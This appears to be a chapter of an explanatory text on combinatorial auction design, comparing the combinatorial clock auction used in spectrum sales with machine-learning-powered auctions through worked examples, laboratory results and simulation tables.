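The learning algorithms of Lahaie and Parkes choose each query to correct a model of the bidder. Governments that sell radio spectrum use a simpler method. In the most established auction with bids on bundles, the combinatorial clock auction (CCA), prices follow a fixed rule and the auctioneer keeps no model of what anyone wants. The auction has two phases:

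1. In each round of the clock phase, the auctioneer announces a price for every good, the same for all bidders, and each bidder names the bundle it would buy. If bidders together want more of a good than there is, its price rises by a fixed percentage for the next round. The phase ends when no good is over-demanded.
2. In the supplementary round, each bidder can raise its bids on bundles it has already named and submit bids on other bundles of its choice.

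The auctioneer then computes the allocation with the highest total of bids from both phases, a step called winner determination. Each clock round is one demand query to every bidder. The supplementary round works like a batch of value queries, except that the bidders decide which bundles to answer for. (Real auctions also have activity rules, which discourage bidders from holding back early on, and complicated payment rules.)

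### Three rounds of the clock

In the earlier camera market, the best allocation gives Ana the body and lens and Ben the tripod, for a welfare of $16. The opening prices are $2.40 for the body and $1.60 each for the lens and tripod. To keep the example short, the price of an over-demanded item rises by 50 percent, far more than in a real auction.

| Round | Body | Lens | Tripod | Ana names | Ben names | Over-demanded |
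|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.40 | $1.60 | $1.60 | all three | body, tripod | body, tripod |
| 2 | $3.60 | $1.60 | $2.40 | body, lens | lens, tripod | lens |
| 3 | $3.60 | $2.40 | $2.40 | body, lens | tripod | nothing |

The third set of prices clears the market, so the allocation is the best one, but the auctioneer still knows little about what that allocation is worth. A bidder who names a bundle must value it at least at its price. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) calls the highest price at which a bidder has named a bundle the bundle's inferred value.

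| Bidder and bundle | Inferred value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: all three | $5.60 | $12 |
| Ana: body, lens | $6.00 | $10 |
| Ben: body, tripod | $4.00 | $9 |
| Ben: lens, tripod | $4.00 | $8 |
| Ben: tripod | $2.40 | $6 |

The other nine values count as zero. Ana's inferred value for all three goods is lower than for the body and lens alone, because the definition does not use free disposal.

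The answers contain more information than these lower bounds. In round 1, Ben added the body to the tripod at a price of $2.40, and in round 3 he left it out at $3.60. So the body must add between $2.40 and $3.60 to the tripod's value for him, and the true amount is $3. Winner determination in the CCA uses only the bids, not these limits on how much an item adds to a bundle's value.

### How large should a price step be?

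*Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) reports that price steps of 5 percent are common and that some auctions use steps of up to 10 percent to save time. A price that has to rise tenfold needs 48 increases at 5 percent but 25 at 10 percent.

In the camera market, raising prices in 5 percent steps would take eleven rounds instead of three. For most of those rounds, Ben would switch between adding the body and adding the lens to his tripod, as each in turn became slightly too expensive.

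Large price steps can overshoot the clearing prices. Suppose the price of each over-demanded good quadruples after each round. In round 2 the body costs $9.60, the lens $1.60 and the tripod $6.40, and both bidders ask for the lens alone. In round 3 the lens costs $6.40 too, and both ask for nothing, so the clock stops with every good unsold.

The auctioneer can still use the bids from earlier rounds, but Ana never named the body and lens as a pair, and Ben never named the tripod alone. Even if both now report their true values for every bundle they did name, the best allocation of those bundles gives everything to Ana, for a welfare of $12. To reach $16, each would have to volunteer a bid on a bundle they never named in the clock phase.

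The right step size is hard to know in advance. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) cites an experiment with a related price rule on simulated markets of single-minded bidders. The experimenters ran each market with 100 different step sizes and kept whichever cleared it fastest. Even with this hindsight, clearing took 21.3 rounds on average.

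### The field record

The first CCA took place in Trinidad and Tobago and raised $25.1 million, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016). *Spectrum Auction Design*, by Bichler, Goeree and colleagues, lists Austria, Australia, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland among the countries that have used the format since 2008, and also discusses a 2013 British auction. In 2012, the Dutch auction covered 41 licenses and the Swiss auction covered 61 in eleven frequency bands. Between 2012 and 2014, CCAs raised more than $20 billion.

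Canada's 2014 auction of licenses in the 700 MHz band ran for 108 clock rounds over 22 business days, or about five rounds a day. In every round, each company still in the auction had to reconsider which licenses to ask for at the new prices, and its decision could commit it to a very large payment.

Each bidder could name at most 108 different bundles in those 108 rounds. A market with 98 licenses, the number that Bichler and colleagues give for Canada's planned sale, has about 3 × 10^29 bundles before any limits on what one company may buy. The supplementary round is supposed to collect bids that the clock rounds missed.

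### Missing bids

In winner determination, the auctioneer treats a bundle as worth nothing to any bidder who did not bid on it. If the best allocation gives a bidder such a bundle, the auctioneer will not recognize it as the best, however carefully it processes the bids it has.

The bids that the British regulator published after the 2013 auction suggest that bidders do not bid on most bundles. Limits on how much spectrum a company could hold left about 750 possible bundles. Bichler and colleagues report that in the supplementary round, bidders bid on between 8 and 62 of them, or 1 to 8 percent. They probably did not consider all the others worthless. Some auctions also limit each bidder to a few hundred bids to keep winner determination manageable.

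A short list of bids does no harm if it contains the right bundles. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom, in *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding*, show that an auction with rising prices leads to an efficient allocation if bidders bid aggressively on the bundles relevant to efficiency and losing bidders bid up to their limits. In the camera market, two bids would be enough: $10 from Ana for the body and lens, and $6 from Ben for the tripod. But Ben has only the prices to guide him, because his own values don't tell him how much Ana wants the other two goods, and that determines whether the tripod alone is the relevant bundle.

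### Student bidders with 24 licenses

Laboratory experiments can measure the loss from missing bids because the experimenters assign the bidders' values. Between June 2012 and March 2013, Bichler and colleagues ran auctions with four bidders each, using students of computer science, mathematics, physics and mechanical engineering. Each auction offered 24 licenses, six in each of four bands. Licenses within a band were interchangeable, so a bundle was a number from zero to six for each band, which gives 2,400 non-empty bundles.

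Each student received a base value per license for every band. Two licenses in the same band were worth 60 percent more than their base values, and the first three were worth 50 percent more. At a base value of 100, for example, two licenses were worth 320, three were worth 450 and four were worth 550. There was no bonus for combining bands.

The experiment compared auctions in which students could bid on any of the 2,400 bundles with auctions that limited them to a menu of twelve bids, each for two, four or six licenses in one band. A student could win one of these bids in each band. The experiment also included the simultaneous multi-round auction, the older standard format, in which prices rise and bidders compete for individual licenses. The weakness of that format is the exposure problem. A bidder who wants two licenses together may win only one, at a price worth paying only if it had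 won both.

| Auction | Possible bids | Efficiency | Licenses unsold, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| simultaneous multi-round | individual licenses | 98.5% | 0 |
| rising prices, menu | 12 | 97.3% | 0 |
| sealed bids, menu | 12 | 97.2% | 0 |
| sealed bids, all bundles | 2,400 | 91.8% | 0.31 |
| CCA | 2,400 | 89.3% | 1.25 |

The four auctions with bundle bids in the table all used the same type of payment rule. The full experiment also included auctions in which winners paid their bids. Across all the auctions, letting bidders bid on every bundle lowered efficiency by an estimated 7.3 percentage points. Efficiency did not differ significantly between auctions with rising prices and those with sealed bids, so the demand queries in the CCA's clock phase did not measurably improve on a single round of sealed bids.

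The loss can arise when licenses go unsold. Suppose two students, each with a base value of 100, compete for a band of six licenses, and each bids only on four. Only one bid can be accepted, so one student wins four licenses worth 550 and two go unsold. Giving each student three licenses would produce a total value of 900, but the auctioneer cannot choose that division because nobody bid on three.

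*Efficiency, Auctioneer Revenue, and Bidding Behavior in the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, by Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf, also compared the CCA with the simultaneous multi-round auction in the laboratory. Students submitted an average of 8.33 out of 2,400 possible bundle bids, although they had time to submit as many as they wanted.

The experiment with the menu somewhat favors short menus, because its values included no bonus for combining bands and the menu did not allow for one. A company that needed licenses in two bands together would risk winning only one of them if it bid on each band separately. The success of the multi-round auction is harder to attribute to the experiment's design, because its bidders faced this exposure problem within every band and, Bichler and colleagues report, handled it well. Students with high values took more risk than those with low values.

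### Which bundles do bidders look at?

Counting bids does not show whether a bidder considered a bundle and decided against bidding on it or never looked at it. Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, investigated this in laboratory auctions with three formats: a clock auction; hierarchical package bidding, in which the auctioneer groups the goods into bundles beforehand and accepts bids only on those; and an auction in which the auctioneer derived item prices from the current bids.

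In all three formats, the bidders' choice of which bundles to consider was the main source of inefficiency, ahead of their strategies and the auction rules. Most bidders picked a few bundles early and stayed with them. In related experiments, Jacob, Scheffel and colleagues recorded which bundles bidders evaluated and when (*Hierarchical Package Bidding*). Most bidders did not evaluate new bundles as the auction went on, though they had enough time and could have earned more by doing so.

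In theory, a bidder answers a demand query by naming the best of all bundles at the stated prices, but these bidders named the best bundle on a short list. The answer still proves that the named bundle is worth at least its price to the bidder, but not that every other bundle would have left the bidder a smaller surplus. The end of the clock phase therefore no longer proves that the allocation is efficient.

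Suppose that Ben considers only the body and tripod as a pair. In round 2 of the three-round clock, he now names this pair at $6.00, although the lens and tripod would cost $4.00. An auctioneer who treated this answer as his true demand would conclude that he values the first pair at least $2 more than the second, when the true difference is $1. Ben also never names the tripod alone. Even with true values for every bundle that either bidder named, the auctioneer's best allocation would give everything to Ana and achieve 75 percent of the benchmark.

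The clock auction that Scheffel and colleagues tested in the laboratory achieved high efficiency in all their experiments, and it had advantages over hierarchical package bidding where the auctioneer's bundles did not suit the bidders. The 89.3 percent in the other experiment therefore applies to one version of the auction and one set of values, and is not typical of clock auctions.

### What the field data cannot show

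No one can calculate the efficiency of a real spectrum auction, because the published data contain bids, not values. A bid may be well below the bidder's value, and a missing bid could mean that the company considered the bundle worthless, never evaluated it, or chose not to bid for strategic reasons. The $20 billion that CCAs raised doesn't measure efficiency either, because revenue could be high even if the licenses went to the wrong companies.

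It is also unclear whether companies choose bundles better or worse than students do. Companies have far more at stake and can spend months preparing, but the students' task was easier in one respect. A spreadsheet gave them the value of every bundle, and in auctions with rising prices they could sort the bundles by surplus at current prices. A phone company has to work out each value with its own business model.

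Regulators therefore have to choose a format without knowing how efficient past auctions were. In a consultation document on an upcoming sale, the Austrian regulator RTR (2018) reserved auctions with bundle bids, such as the CCA, for cases with strong synergies within or across bands. Otherwise, it favored a tested format with simple rules that lets bidders respond when they are outbid. It also listed a low risk of unsold licenses among the goals. In the CCA, companies cannot respond to their rivals' supplementary bids, because everyone submits them at the same time.

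European day-ahead and intraday electricity auctions let participants submit a set of bundle bids of which at most one can win, much like the supplementary bids in a CCA. In *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions*, Hübner and Hug (2025) find that limiting the number of these bids can lower welfare, and propose tools to help participants choose which bundles to bid on.

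## How does a learning auction choose its next question?

In the combinatorial clock auction, bidders' answers affect the next prices only through the number of bidders who want each good. A learning auction instead fits a statistical model to each bidder's answers, uses it to predict how the bidder would answer other questions, and chooses the next question based on these predictions. The models can be wrong, and the auction stops after a fixed number of questions, so unlike the method of Lahaie and Parkes, it cannot guarantee efficiency. The evidence for learning auctions comes from simulations.

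### Choosing a bundle to ask about

Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2021), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, present a design for value queries called MLCA:

1. Ask each bidder for its value for some randomly chosen bundles, 50 or 60 in their main tests.
2. Fit a model to each bidder's answers that predicts its value for every bundle.
3. Find the allocation with the highest total predicted value.
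4. Ask each bidder for its value for the bundle it would receive in that allocation. If the bidder has already valued this bundle, use the best allocation that gives it a new one.
5. Return to step 2 until each bidder has answered a set number of queries.
6. Choose the final allocation using only the values that bidders reported.

The answers are useful because the bundles in step 3 can all be allocated together. An auctioneer who chose each bidder's question separately might ask everyone about bundles that contain the same popular license, and at most one of those bundles could be part of the final allocation. A wrong prediction can waste a query, but step 6 prevents it from crediting a bidder with a value the bidder never reported.

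The auctioneer also repeats steps 2 to 4 with one bidder left out at a time. It needs these answers to calculate payments, because each winner's payment depends on how much welfare the other bidders could achieve without that winner.

Suppose the first queries in the camera market cover each good alone and all three together. Ana answers $2 for the body, $2 for the lens, $3 for the tripod and $12 for everything. Ben answers $4, $3, $6 and $10. The model gives each good a value and each pair of goods a bonus or a discount. Ana's goods are worth $5 more together than apart. Her answers don't show which pair is responsible, so the model splits the $5 equally and gives each pair a bonus of about $1.67. Ben's goods are worth $3 less together, so each pair gets a discount of $1.

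| Ana gets | Ben gets | Predicted welfare | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | nothing | $12.00 | $12 |
| body, lens | tripod | $11.67 | $16 |
| lens | body, tripod | $11.00 | $11 |
| lens, tripod | body | $10.67 | $9 |
| body | lens, tripod | $10.00 | $10 |
| nothing | all three | $10.00 | $10 |
| body, tripod | lens | $9.67 | $8 |
| tripod | body, lens | $9.00 | $9 |

The top allocation gives Ana everything, but she has already valued that bundle. The second is the highest-ranked allocation that gives her a new bundle, so the auctioneer asks her about the body and lens, and she answers $10. The third is the highest-ranked one that gives Ben a new bundle, and he values the body and tripod at $9. After ten value queries in total, the auctioneer can find the best allocation. The model was wrong about Ana's values for all three pairs, but it ranked the right allocation high enough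 for the auctioneer to ask about it.

### Simulated spectrum auctions

Weiss, Lubin and Seuken, in *SATS*, present software that generates spectrum markets in which experimenters know every valuation. Tests of learning auctions use four of its domains:

- **GSVM** has 18 licenses arranged in two circles and seven bidders. A bidder's value depends on how many of the licenses that interest it are in the bundle.
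- **LSVM** has 18 licenses on a grid and six bidders. A bidder wants connected licenses near a favorite one, and most bidders care about only a small number of bundles.
- **SRVM** has only three different kinds of license, with several identical copies, which makes it easy to solve.
- **MRVM** has 98 licenses, spread over several regions and frequency bands, and ten bidders. It imitates large American and Canadian auctions.

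A model for these markets has to predict well, but the auctioneer must also be able to search for the best allocation under it. Brero and colleagues compared four types of model in LSVM, training each on 100 random answers per bidder. A flexible model had an average error of 13.5, compared with 17.0 for a model of single goods and pairs like the one in the example. But the search under the flexible model reached its one-minute time limit, while the search under the pair model took half a second. The pair model's allocation was 90.6 percent efficient, compared with 84.7 percent for the flexible model and 76.4 percent for a purely additive model, which cannot represent complements or substitutes.

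They then compared MLCA, using the pair model, with the CCA. The CCA's result depends on what bidders do in the supplementary round, so they simulated three cases. In the first, bidders submit no more bids. In the second, bidders raise their clock bids to their true values. In the third, bidders also bid their true values for the bundles that are most profitable at the final clock prices.

| Domain | MLCA | CCA, clock bids only | CCA, clock bids raised | CCA, with extra bundles |
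|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 100.0% | 88.8% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| LSVM | 99.6% | 82.4% | 91.0% | 99.9% |
| MRVM | 96.4% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 94.2% |

Each bidder in MLCA answered 100 value queries in GSVM and 500 in the other two domains. In the last column, bidders can bid on the same number of extra bundles, in addition to answering more than 100 rounds of demand queries. With 500 extra bids, most LSVM bidders can describe nearly everything they want. In MRVM, bidders are interested in far too many bundles to do this, and MLCA is 2.2 percentage points ahead.

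The students in the laboratory submitted about eight bundle bids each, which is very different from what the last column assumes. But MLCA is also demanding, because bidders must give exact values for hundreds of bundles they did not choose. Several companies in Canada's 2014 auction reached the limit of 500 bids, so the number alone is feasible for a large company.

### Asking about what might be good

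MLCA can get stuck when its model underestimates a bundle. Allocations that contain the bundle then look poor, so the auctioneer doesn't ask about it and the error remains. *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment* (Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a design called BOCA, which replaces each prediction in step 3 with an optimistic estimate. The estimate should match the bidder's answer for a bundle they have already valued, and it is higher than the prediction for bundles very different from those. An allocation can therefore look attractive because the auctioneer knows little about it. If it turns out to be poor, the bidders' answers lower the estimates and the auctioneer tries other allocations.

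Free disposal provides a strict upper limit for the estimate. Ana's first four answers, for example, limit her value for each pair to $12. The limit often jumps when one good is added to a bundle the bidder has valued, then stays flat as more goods are added. An auctioneer who used it as the estimate would keep asking about known bundles plus one good, since those leave the most goods for everyone else. To avoid this, BOCA trains a neural network to give estimates between the ordinary prediction and the upper limit, with settings that control how far they rise above the prediction.

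With 100 queries per bidder, BOCA was clearly better than the same kind of auction without optimistic estimates only in SRVM, where the efficiency loss fell from 0.23 to 0.06 percent. Its average loss was also lower in LSVM and MRVM, but chance could explain those differences. Random search with the same number of queries had an efficiency loss of between 29 and 49 percent, so most of the benefit comes from having a model.

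### How far are prices from clearing?

Soumalias and colleagues argue that value queries demand too much of bidders to be practical in real auctions, and they build their learning auction on demand queries. An auctioneer who asks only demand queries has to choose prices instead of bundles. The clearing gap measures how far a set of prices is from clearing the market. For prices p, it is

G(p) = Σ_i max_S [v_i(S) − Σ_{j∈S} p_j] + Σ_j p_j − W*,

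where W* is the full-information benchmark. In words, it is the sum of the bidders' largest possible surpluses, plus the sum of all prices, minus the best welfare. The first two terms are what the linear program's dual minimizes.

The gap is zero exactly when the prices clear the market. To see why, take a best allocation. Its welfare W* is the sum of the surpluses that bidders get from their assigned bundles and the prices of the goods that are sold. Subtracting this from the first two terms leaves two kinds of shortfall:

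- for each bidder, the difference between its largest possible surplus and the surplus from its assigned bundle
- for each unsold good, its price

None of these amounts can be negative, so the gap is zero only if every bidder gets a bundle it most prefers and every unsold good is free, which is the definition of clearing prices. Conversely, any allocation that clearing prices support is optimal and has neither kind of shortfall, so the gap is zero.

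The gap shrinks to zero over the three clock rounds from the earlier camera auction, in which the benchmark is $16:

| Round | Sum of prices | Ana's largest surplus | Ben's largest surplus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.60 | $6.40 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | $7.60 | $4.80 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| 3 | $8.40 | $4.00 | $3.60 | $0 |

In the earlier market with two goods and no clearing prices, the gap never falls below $2.

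Demand answers show which way to move the prices. Raising a good's price by one cent adds one cent to the sum of prices but takes one cent from the surplus of every bidder who is buying the good. The gap therefore falls by one cent if two bidders want the good and rises by one cent if nobody does. The CCA's rule of raising the price of over-demanded goods thus tends to reduce the gap, but each step takes a round. A learning auction can take many such steps within its models before it queries the bidders.

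### Bayesian pricing

*A Bayesian Clearing Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero and Lahaie, 2017) starts with the auctioneer's beliefs about the bidders before the auction, which might come from past sales. Each bidder is single-minded, meaning it wants only one particular bundle. The auctioneer knows which bundle that is but not what the bidder would pay, and represents its belief about that value as a bell curve. In each round, the auctioneer posts the prices that score highest under its beliefs, learns which bidders would buy their bundles, and updates its beliefs.

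The score is the average of e^(−L) over the values the bidders might have, where L is the sum of their surpluses and the prices. If the values were known, L would equal the clearing gap plus W*, which doesn't depend on the prices, so clearing prices would have the highest score. When the values are uncertain, prices score higher if they would clear or nearly clear the market for many likely values.

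For example, suppose the auctioneer represents its estimate of a bidder's value for a bundle as a bell curve with an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $3, and the bundle's price is $10. If the bidder declines, its value is probably below $10. The auctioneer fits a new bell curve to the lower half of the old one, with an average of about $7.60 and a standard deviation of about $1.80. The update allows for mistaken answers, so one mistake can't rule out the bidder's true value.

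The auction's speed depends on the auctioneer's initial beliefs about the bidders' values. In one test, two bidders would each pay $4 for a different good, and a third would pay $10 for the pair. The auctioneer knew the $4 values but wrongly expected the third bidder's value to be about $4. The auction was fastest when the standard deviation of this estimate was about $3 to $4. If it was too low, the auctioneer needed many answers to correct the error, and if it was too high, many rounds to narrow the range of possible values. When the initial estimate was correct, more uncertainty only added rounds.

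Brero and Lahaie then ran larger tests with the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite (CATS), an older generator whose four domains imitate markets such as those for truck routes and real estate. Each market had 12 goods and ten bidders. The Bayesian auction cleared nearly as many markets as the clock auction did, even when the experimenters chose the clock auction's step size for each market with hindsight. In markets that all the auctions cleared, the Bayesian auction almost always needed fewer than ten rounds.

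*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Bayesian Learning* (Brero, Lahaie and Seuken, 2018) extended the method to bidders with any kind of valuation. Paul Tosta and colleagues report that the extended method took an average of 4.5 rounds in the test described earlier, compared with 21.3 for the clock auction with hindsight.

Soumalias and colleagues object that the method ignores the similarity between bundles that share goods, and that it uses only the fact that the named bundle is worth more than its price from each answer. They also find its computations too slow for medium-sized markets, and note that its designers reported how often markets cleared but not how efficient the allocations were.

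### Training a network on purchases

ML-CCA replaces the clock phase of the combinatorial clock auction (CCA). It models each bidder with a neural network whose weights cannot be negative, so adding goods never lowers a predicted value. Such networks can represent any valuation with this property, which is called free disposal.

The model is trained on each round's prices and the bundles that bidders named, not on their values. For each past round, the auctioneer computes which bundle the model predicts the bidder would name. If the bidder named a different one, the error is the difference between the two bundles' predicted surpluses. In the second clock round of the camera auction, for example, the prices were $3.60 for the body, $1.60 for the lens and $2.40 for the tripod, and Ana named the body and lens. Suppose the model predicts a bundle's value by adding $2 for the body, $2 for the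 lens and $3 for the tripod. It then predicts that she would name the lens and tripod, with a surplus of $1, while the body and lens have a predicted surplus of −$1.20. The error is $2.20, and training changes the model's weights to reduce it. Once the error is zero for every round, the model is consistent with all the bidder's answers, because no bundle has a higher predicted surplus than the one the bidder named at that round's prices.

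Purchases show how bundles compare in value, but not how much each one is worth. After 50 answers from a simulated MRVM bidder, the model's values for the named bundles were all off by about the same amount, but were otherwise almost exactly right. This shared error doesn't matter for choosing prices, because adding the same amount to every bundle's value doesn't change which bundle is best.

To choose the next prices, the auctioneer predicts demand from the models, raises the prices of over-demanded goods, lowers those of goods with too few buyers, and repeats this many times to reduce the predicted clearing gap. It raises prices faster than it lowers them, to end at prices where the models predict no over-demand. If the market still doesn't clear, the auctioneer will have to combine bundles that bidders named in various rounds, and it helps if those bundles don't overlap. Unlike in the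 CCA, prices can fall from one round to the next.

Soumalias and colleagues tested both auctions on 100 markets per domain, with up to 100 rounds each. ML-CCA used its first 20 rounds (50 in the MRVM domain) to collect training data, setting prices by the CCA's rule but with larger steps.

| Domain | Efficiency, clock bids only: ML-CCA / CCA | Efficiency, clock bids raised: ML-CCA / CCA | Markets cleared: ML-CCA / CCA |
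|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 98.2% / 90.4% | 98.9% / 93.6% | 56% / 3% |
| LSVM | 91.6% / 82.6% | 96.4% / 91.6% | 26% / 0% |
| SRVM | 99.6% / 99.6% | 99.9% / 99.8% | 13% / 8% |
| MRVM | 93.0% / 92.4% | 93.3% / 92.6% | 0% / 0% |

The advantage is large in the two domains with 18 licenses, where ML-CCA achieved more in 50 rounds than the CCA did in 100. In MRVM, the domain most like a national auction, the gain from clock bids is only 0.6 percentage points. No item prices clear the market in any of the MRVM instances, so even perfect models would not lead to clearing prices. If bidders also reported their true values for the 100 most profitable bundles, the two auctions would be within about half a percentage point of each other in every domain.

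Computing the next prices took less than 45 minutes per round on average, which could roughly fit the pace of Canada's 2014 auction.

These simulations assume that every bidder names its best bundle, whereas the students in the laboratory chose from a short list. Mistaken answers could do more damage in ML-CCA because, unlike the CCA, it draws conclusions about all other bundles from each answer.

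Some field evidence supports the assumption. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) reports that a model of bidders who simply demand their best bundle in each round gave good predictions of the outcomes of Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz licenses. But this doesn't show that the companies considered every bundle, because a company that consistently picks the best bundle from its own short list could produce much the same bidding data.

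### Is the price most likely to clear the best question?

Bayesian pricing and ML-CCA both post prices that seem closest to clearing. If such prices fail to clear, the auctioneer may learn little from the answers. Paul Tosta and colleagues show this with a single good and two bidders, whose values the auctioneer knows to be one of three pairs:

| Pair | Values | Probability | Clearing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
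| low | $2 and $1 | 25% | $1 to $2 |
| middle | $4 and $3 | 35% | $3 to $4 |
| high | $6 and $5 | 40% | $5 to $6 |

The price most likely to clear is $5, with a probability of 40 percent. Nobody buys at $5 if the values are low or middle, so a failure doesn't show which they are. The auctioneer then tries $3, and if that fails too, $1. On average this takes 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.85 rounds.

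A first price of $3.50 has only a 35 percent chance of clearing, but if it fails, the bidders' responses show whether their values are low (nobody buys) or high (both want the good). The second price therefore always clears, and the average is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.65 rounds, which is the lowest possible.

The Bayesian rule chooses the worse opening price only at some precision settings. It gives partial credit to prices that nearly clear the market, and the precision setting controls how quickly this credit shrinks as prices get further from clearing. At the default setting of 1, a price of $5 scores 0.541 and a price of $4 scores 0.531, so the rule opens with $5 and needs 1.85 rounds. At a setting of 0.1, the scores are 0.902 and 0.917, so the rule opens with $4, which also separates the low values from the high ones, and needs 1.65 rounds. The choice switches at a setting of about 0.8.

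The loss can be arbitrarily large for an auctioneer who considers only the chance of clearing immediately. Suppose there are K possible pairs of values, each with its own range of clearing prices, and higher pairs are more likely, with probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 3, ..., K. This auctioneer always tests the highest remaining pair. If the price fails, nobody buys, which rules out only that pair. The number of rounds is therefore K + 1 minus the true pair's position, counting from the lowest. The average position is (2K + 1)/3, so the auction takes (K + 2)/3 rounds on average.

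An auctioneer who tests the middle pair instead can rule out at least half of the remaining pairs with each failure, so the search takes at most log2(K + 1) rounds, rounded up. With 100 possible pairs, the first auctioneer needs 34 rounds on average and the second needs at most 7. With 1,000 pairs, the first needs 334 on average and the second needs at most 10.

### Learning a whole sequence of prices

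Paul Tosta and colleagues built FastCombo to plan ahead in this way. Before the real auction, it trains a neural network on many simulated auctions using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to the total reward it earns over many steps. In the example with one good, training subtracted one point per round, so it could credit a price for making a later round successful. All five trained networks learned to open with a price between $3.43 and $3.63 and achieved the best possible average of 1.65 rounds.

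For markets with many goods, the network receives the limits that past answers place on each bidder's value, a record of earlier prices and demand, and information about which bidders want which goods. It then computes all the new prices together. Training in these markets rewarded small clearing gaps instead of counting rounds, because counting rounds would score all prices that fail to clear the market equally.

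The main test used the four CATS domains, with 12 goods, ten single-minded bidders and 5,000 test auctions per domain. The table compares FastCombo with Bayesian pricing at its default setting. The third column shows how often any item prices could clear the market. The round counts cover only auctions that all the tested methods cleared.

| Domain | Cleared: FastCombo / Bayesian | Clearable with item prices | Rounds: FastCombo / Bayesian |
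|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 68.7% / 71.3% | 72.3% | 6.6 / 3.5 |
| Paths | 95.1% / 95.5% | 97.5% | 8.0 / 4.5 |
| Regions | 94.2% / 95.5% | 96.2% | 4.8 / 3.3 |
| Scheduling | 97.6% / 98.4% | 99.9% | 4.6 / 4.9 |

FastCombo needed more rounds than Bayesian pricing in three of the four domains, so the advantage of planning ahead in the small example did not carry over. FastCombo computed its prices roughly 300 to 900 times as fast, taking at most 35 milliseconds per auction, but Bayesian pricing still took no more than about half a minute. Saving rounds matters far more than saving seconds of computation in an auction where companies need hours to answer each query.

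Paul Tosta and colleagues list several limits of FastCombo. The auctioneer knows which bundle each bidder wants, the bidders answer truthfully, and the simulator uses their private values to check whether the prices clear the market, then passes the result to the auctioneer. FastCombo must be trained separately for each domain and has not yet been tested on larger markets, spectrum valuations or strategic bidders.

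### Searching with prices and checking with values

*Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (Hwang, 2026) applies a learning design to large investors who trade shares privately with each other. The value of one trade depends on the investor's other trades, since buying one share may offset the risk of selling another. The platform first sends demand queries to find promising combinations of trades. It then asks each investor for the value of their part of the best allocation found so far, and uses a model to choose further value queries.

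In simulations based on share prices from the United States, Korea, Japan and Germany, each investor answered 18 queries. Twelve demand queries followed by six value queries achieved 88 percent efficiency, compared with 50 percent for demand queries alone and 48 percent for value queries alone.

The demand queries identified the right trades but not their values. The platform could have reached 97 percent with the true values of the combinations that investors named, but it had only cautious lower limits on those values and reached 48 percent. Value queries alone gave exact values, but for poorly chosen combinations. The 88 percent may be optimistic for real investors, because the platform's model has the same mathematical form as the simulated valuations.

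## Should an auction ask about prices first and values later?

Hwang's platform for share trades begins with demand queries and ends with value queries. The Machine Learning-powered Hybrid Combinatorial Auction (MLHCA), which Soumalias and colleagues presented in 2025, uses the same order to sell spectrum licenses. They reason that demand queries quickly lead the auctioneer to bundles that bidders want, but often cannot show which bundles to combine in the final allocation.

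### One price list or sixty random bundles

Learning auctions that use only value queries, such as MLCA and BOCA, start by asking about random bundles, because the auctioneer doesn't yet know which ones matter. Soumalias and colleagues prove that a single random demand query can lead to far more welfare than any fixed number of random value queries.

Suppose an auctioneer is selling twenty goods. Ben would pay $1,000 for all of them together and nothing for less, while Ana would pay $1 in total for any one or more of them. If the auctioneer asks each bidder about 60 random bundles, the chance that one of Ben's questions covers all twenty goods is about one in 17,500. Otherwise he answers zero every time, Ana wins, and welfare is $1.

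Now suppose the auctioneer draws a random price between $0 and $20 for each good and sends one demand query. Ben names all twenty goods, which cost at most $400. Ana names at most one good, and only if it costs less than $1. Ben's bid is higher, so he gets everything and welfare is $1,000.

A value query about all the goods together would have worked just as well, so this example counts only against random value queries. The earlier market with a hidden bundle of ten goods is a stronger case for demand queries, because one demand query finds the bundle, whereas no way of choosing value queries finds it quickly.

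Random value queries may also be hard to answer. Soumalias and colleagues compare them to asking someone shopping for a birthday cake what 30 frying pans and 500 coconuts are worth. With price tags on the shelves, the shopper can leave the frying pans behind without working out their exact value. This argument draws on conversations with practitioners, and the experiments did not measure effort. The shopper in the comparison also considers only a few products, as the students in the laboratory auctions did, rather than finding the best of all possible bundles.

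### Two licenses at one price

Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some markets, no set of demand queries leads to efficiency much above 50 percent, even if bidders also report their true values for every bundle they named in their answers.

The problem appears in a small market where two identical licenses are for sale at a common price. Ana values one license at $4 and both at $10. Ben values one license at $9 and has no use for a second. The best allocation gives each of them one license, for a welfare of $13.

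| Price per license | Ana's surplus from one | Ana's surplus from both | Ana names | Ben names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | both | one |
| $4.50 | −$0.50 | $1.00 | both | one |
| $5.50 | −$1.50 | −$1.00 | nothing | one |
| $8.50 | −$4.50 | −$7.00 | nothing | one |

Ana never asks for just one license, whatever the price. The second license adds $6 to her value and the first only $4, so whenever the first is worth buying, the second is too. Ana therefore bids only on both licenses together, while Ben bids only on one. The auctioneer can't accept both Ana's bid and Ben's, so even if the bids state true values, the best the auctioneer can do is give both licenses to Ana. This yields a welfare of $10 out of a possible $13, or 77 percent.

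One value query recovers the rest. After the four rounds in the table, Ana's bid for both licenses is $9 and Ben's bid for one is $8.50. The auctioneer asks Ana what one license is worth, and she answers $4. Giving each bidder one license now totals $12.50, which beats the $9 from giving Ana both. Unlike Ana, the auctioneer has both bidders' answers, so it can work out that a single license is the bundle to ask her about.

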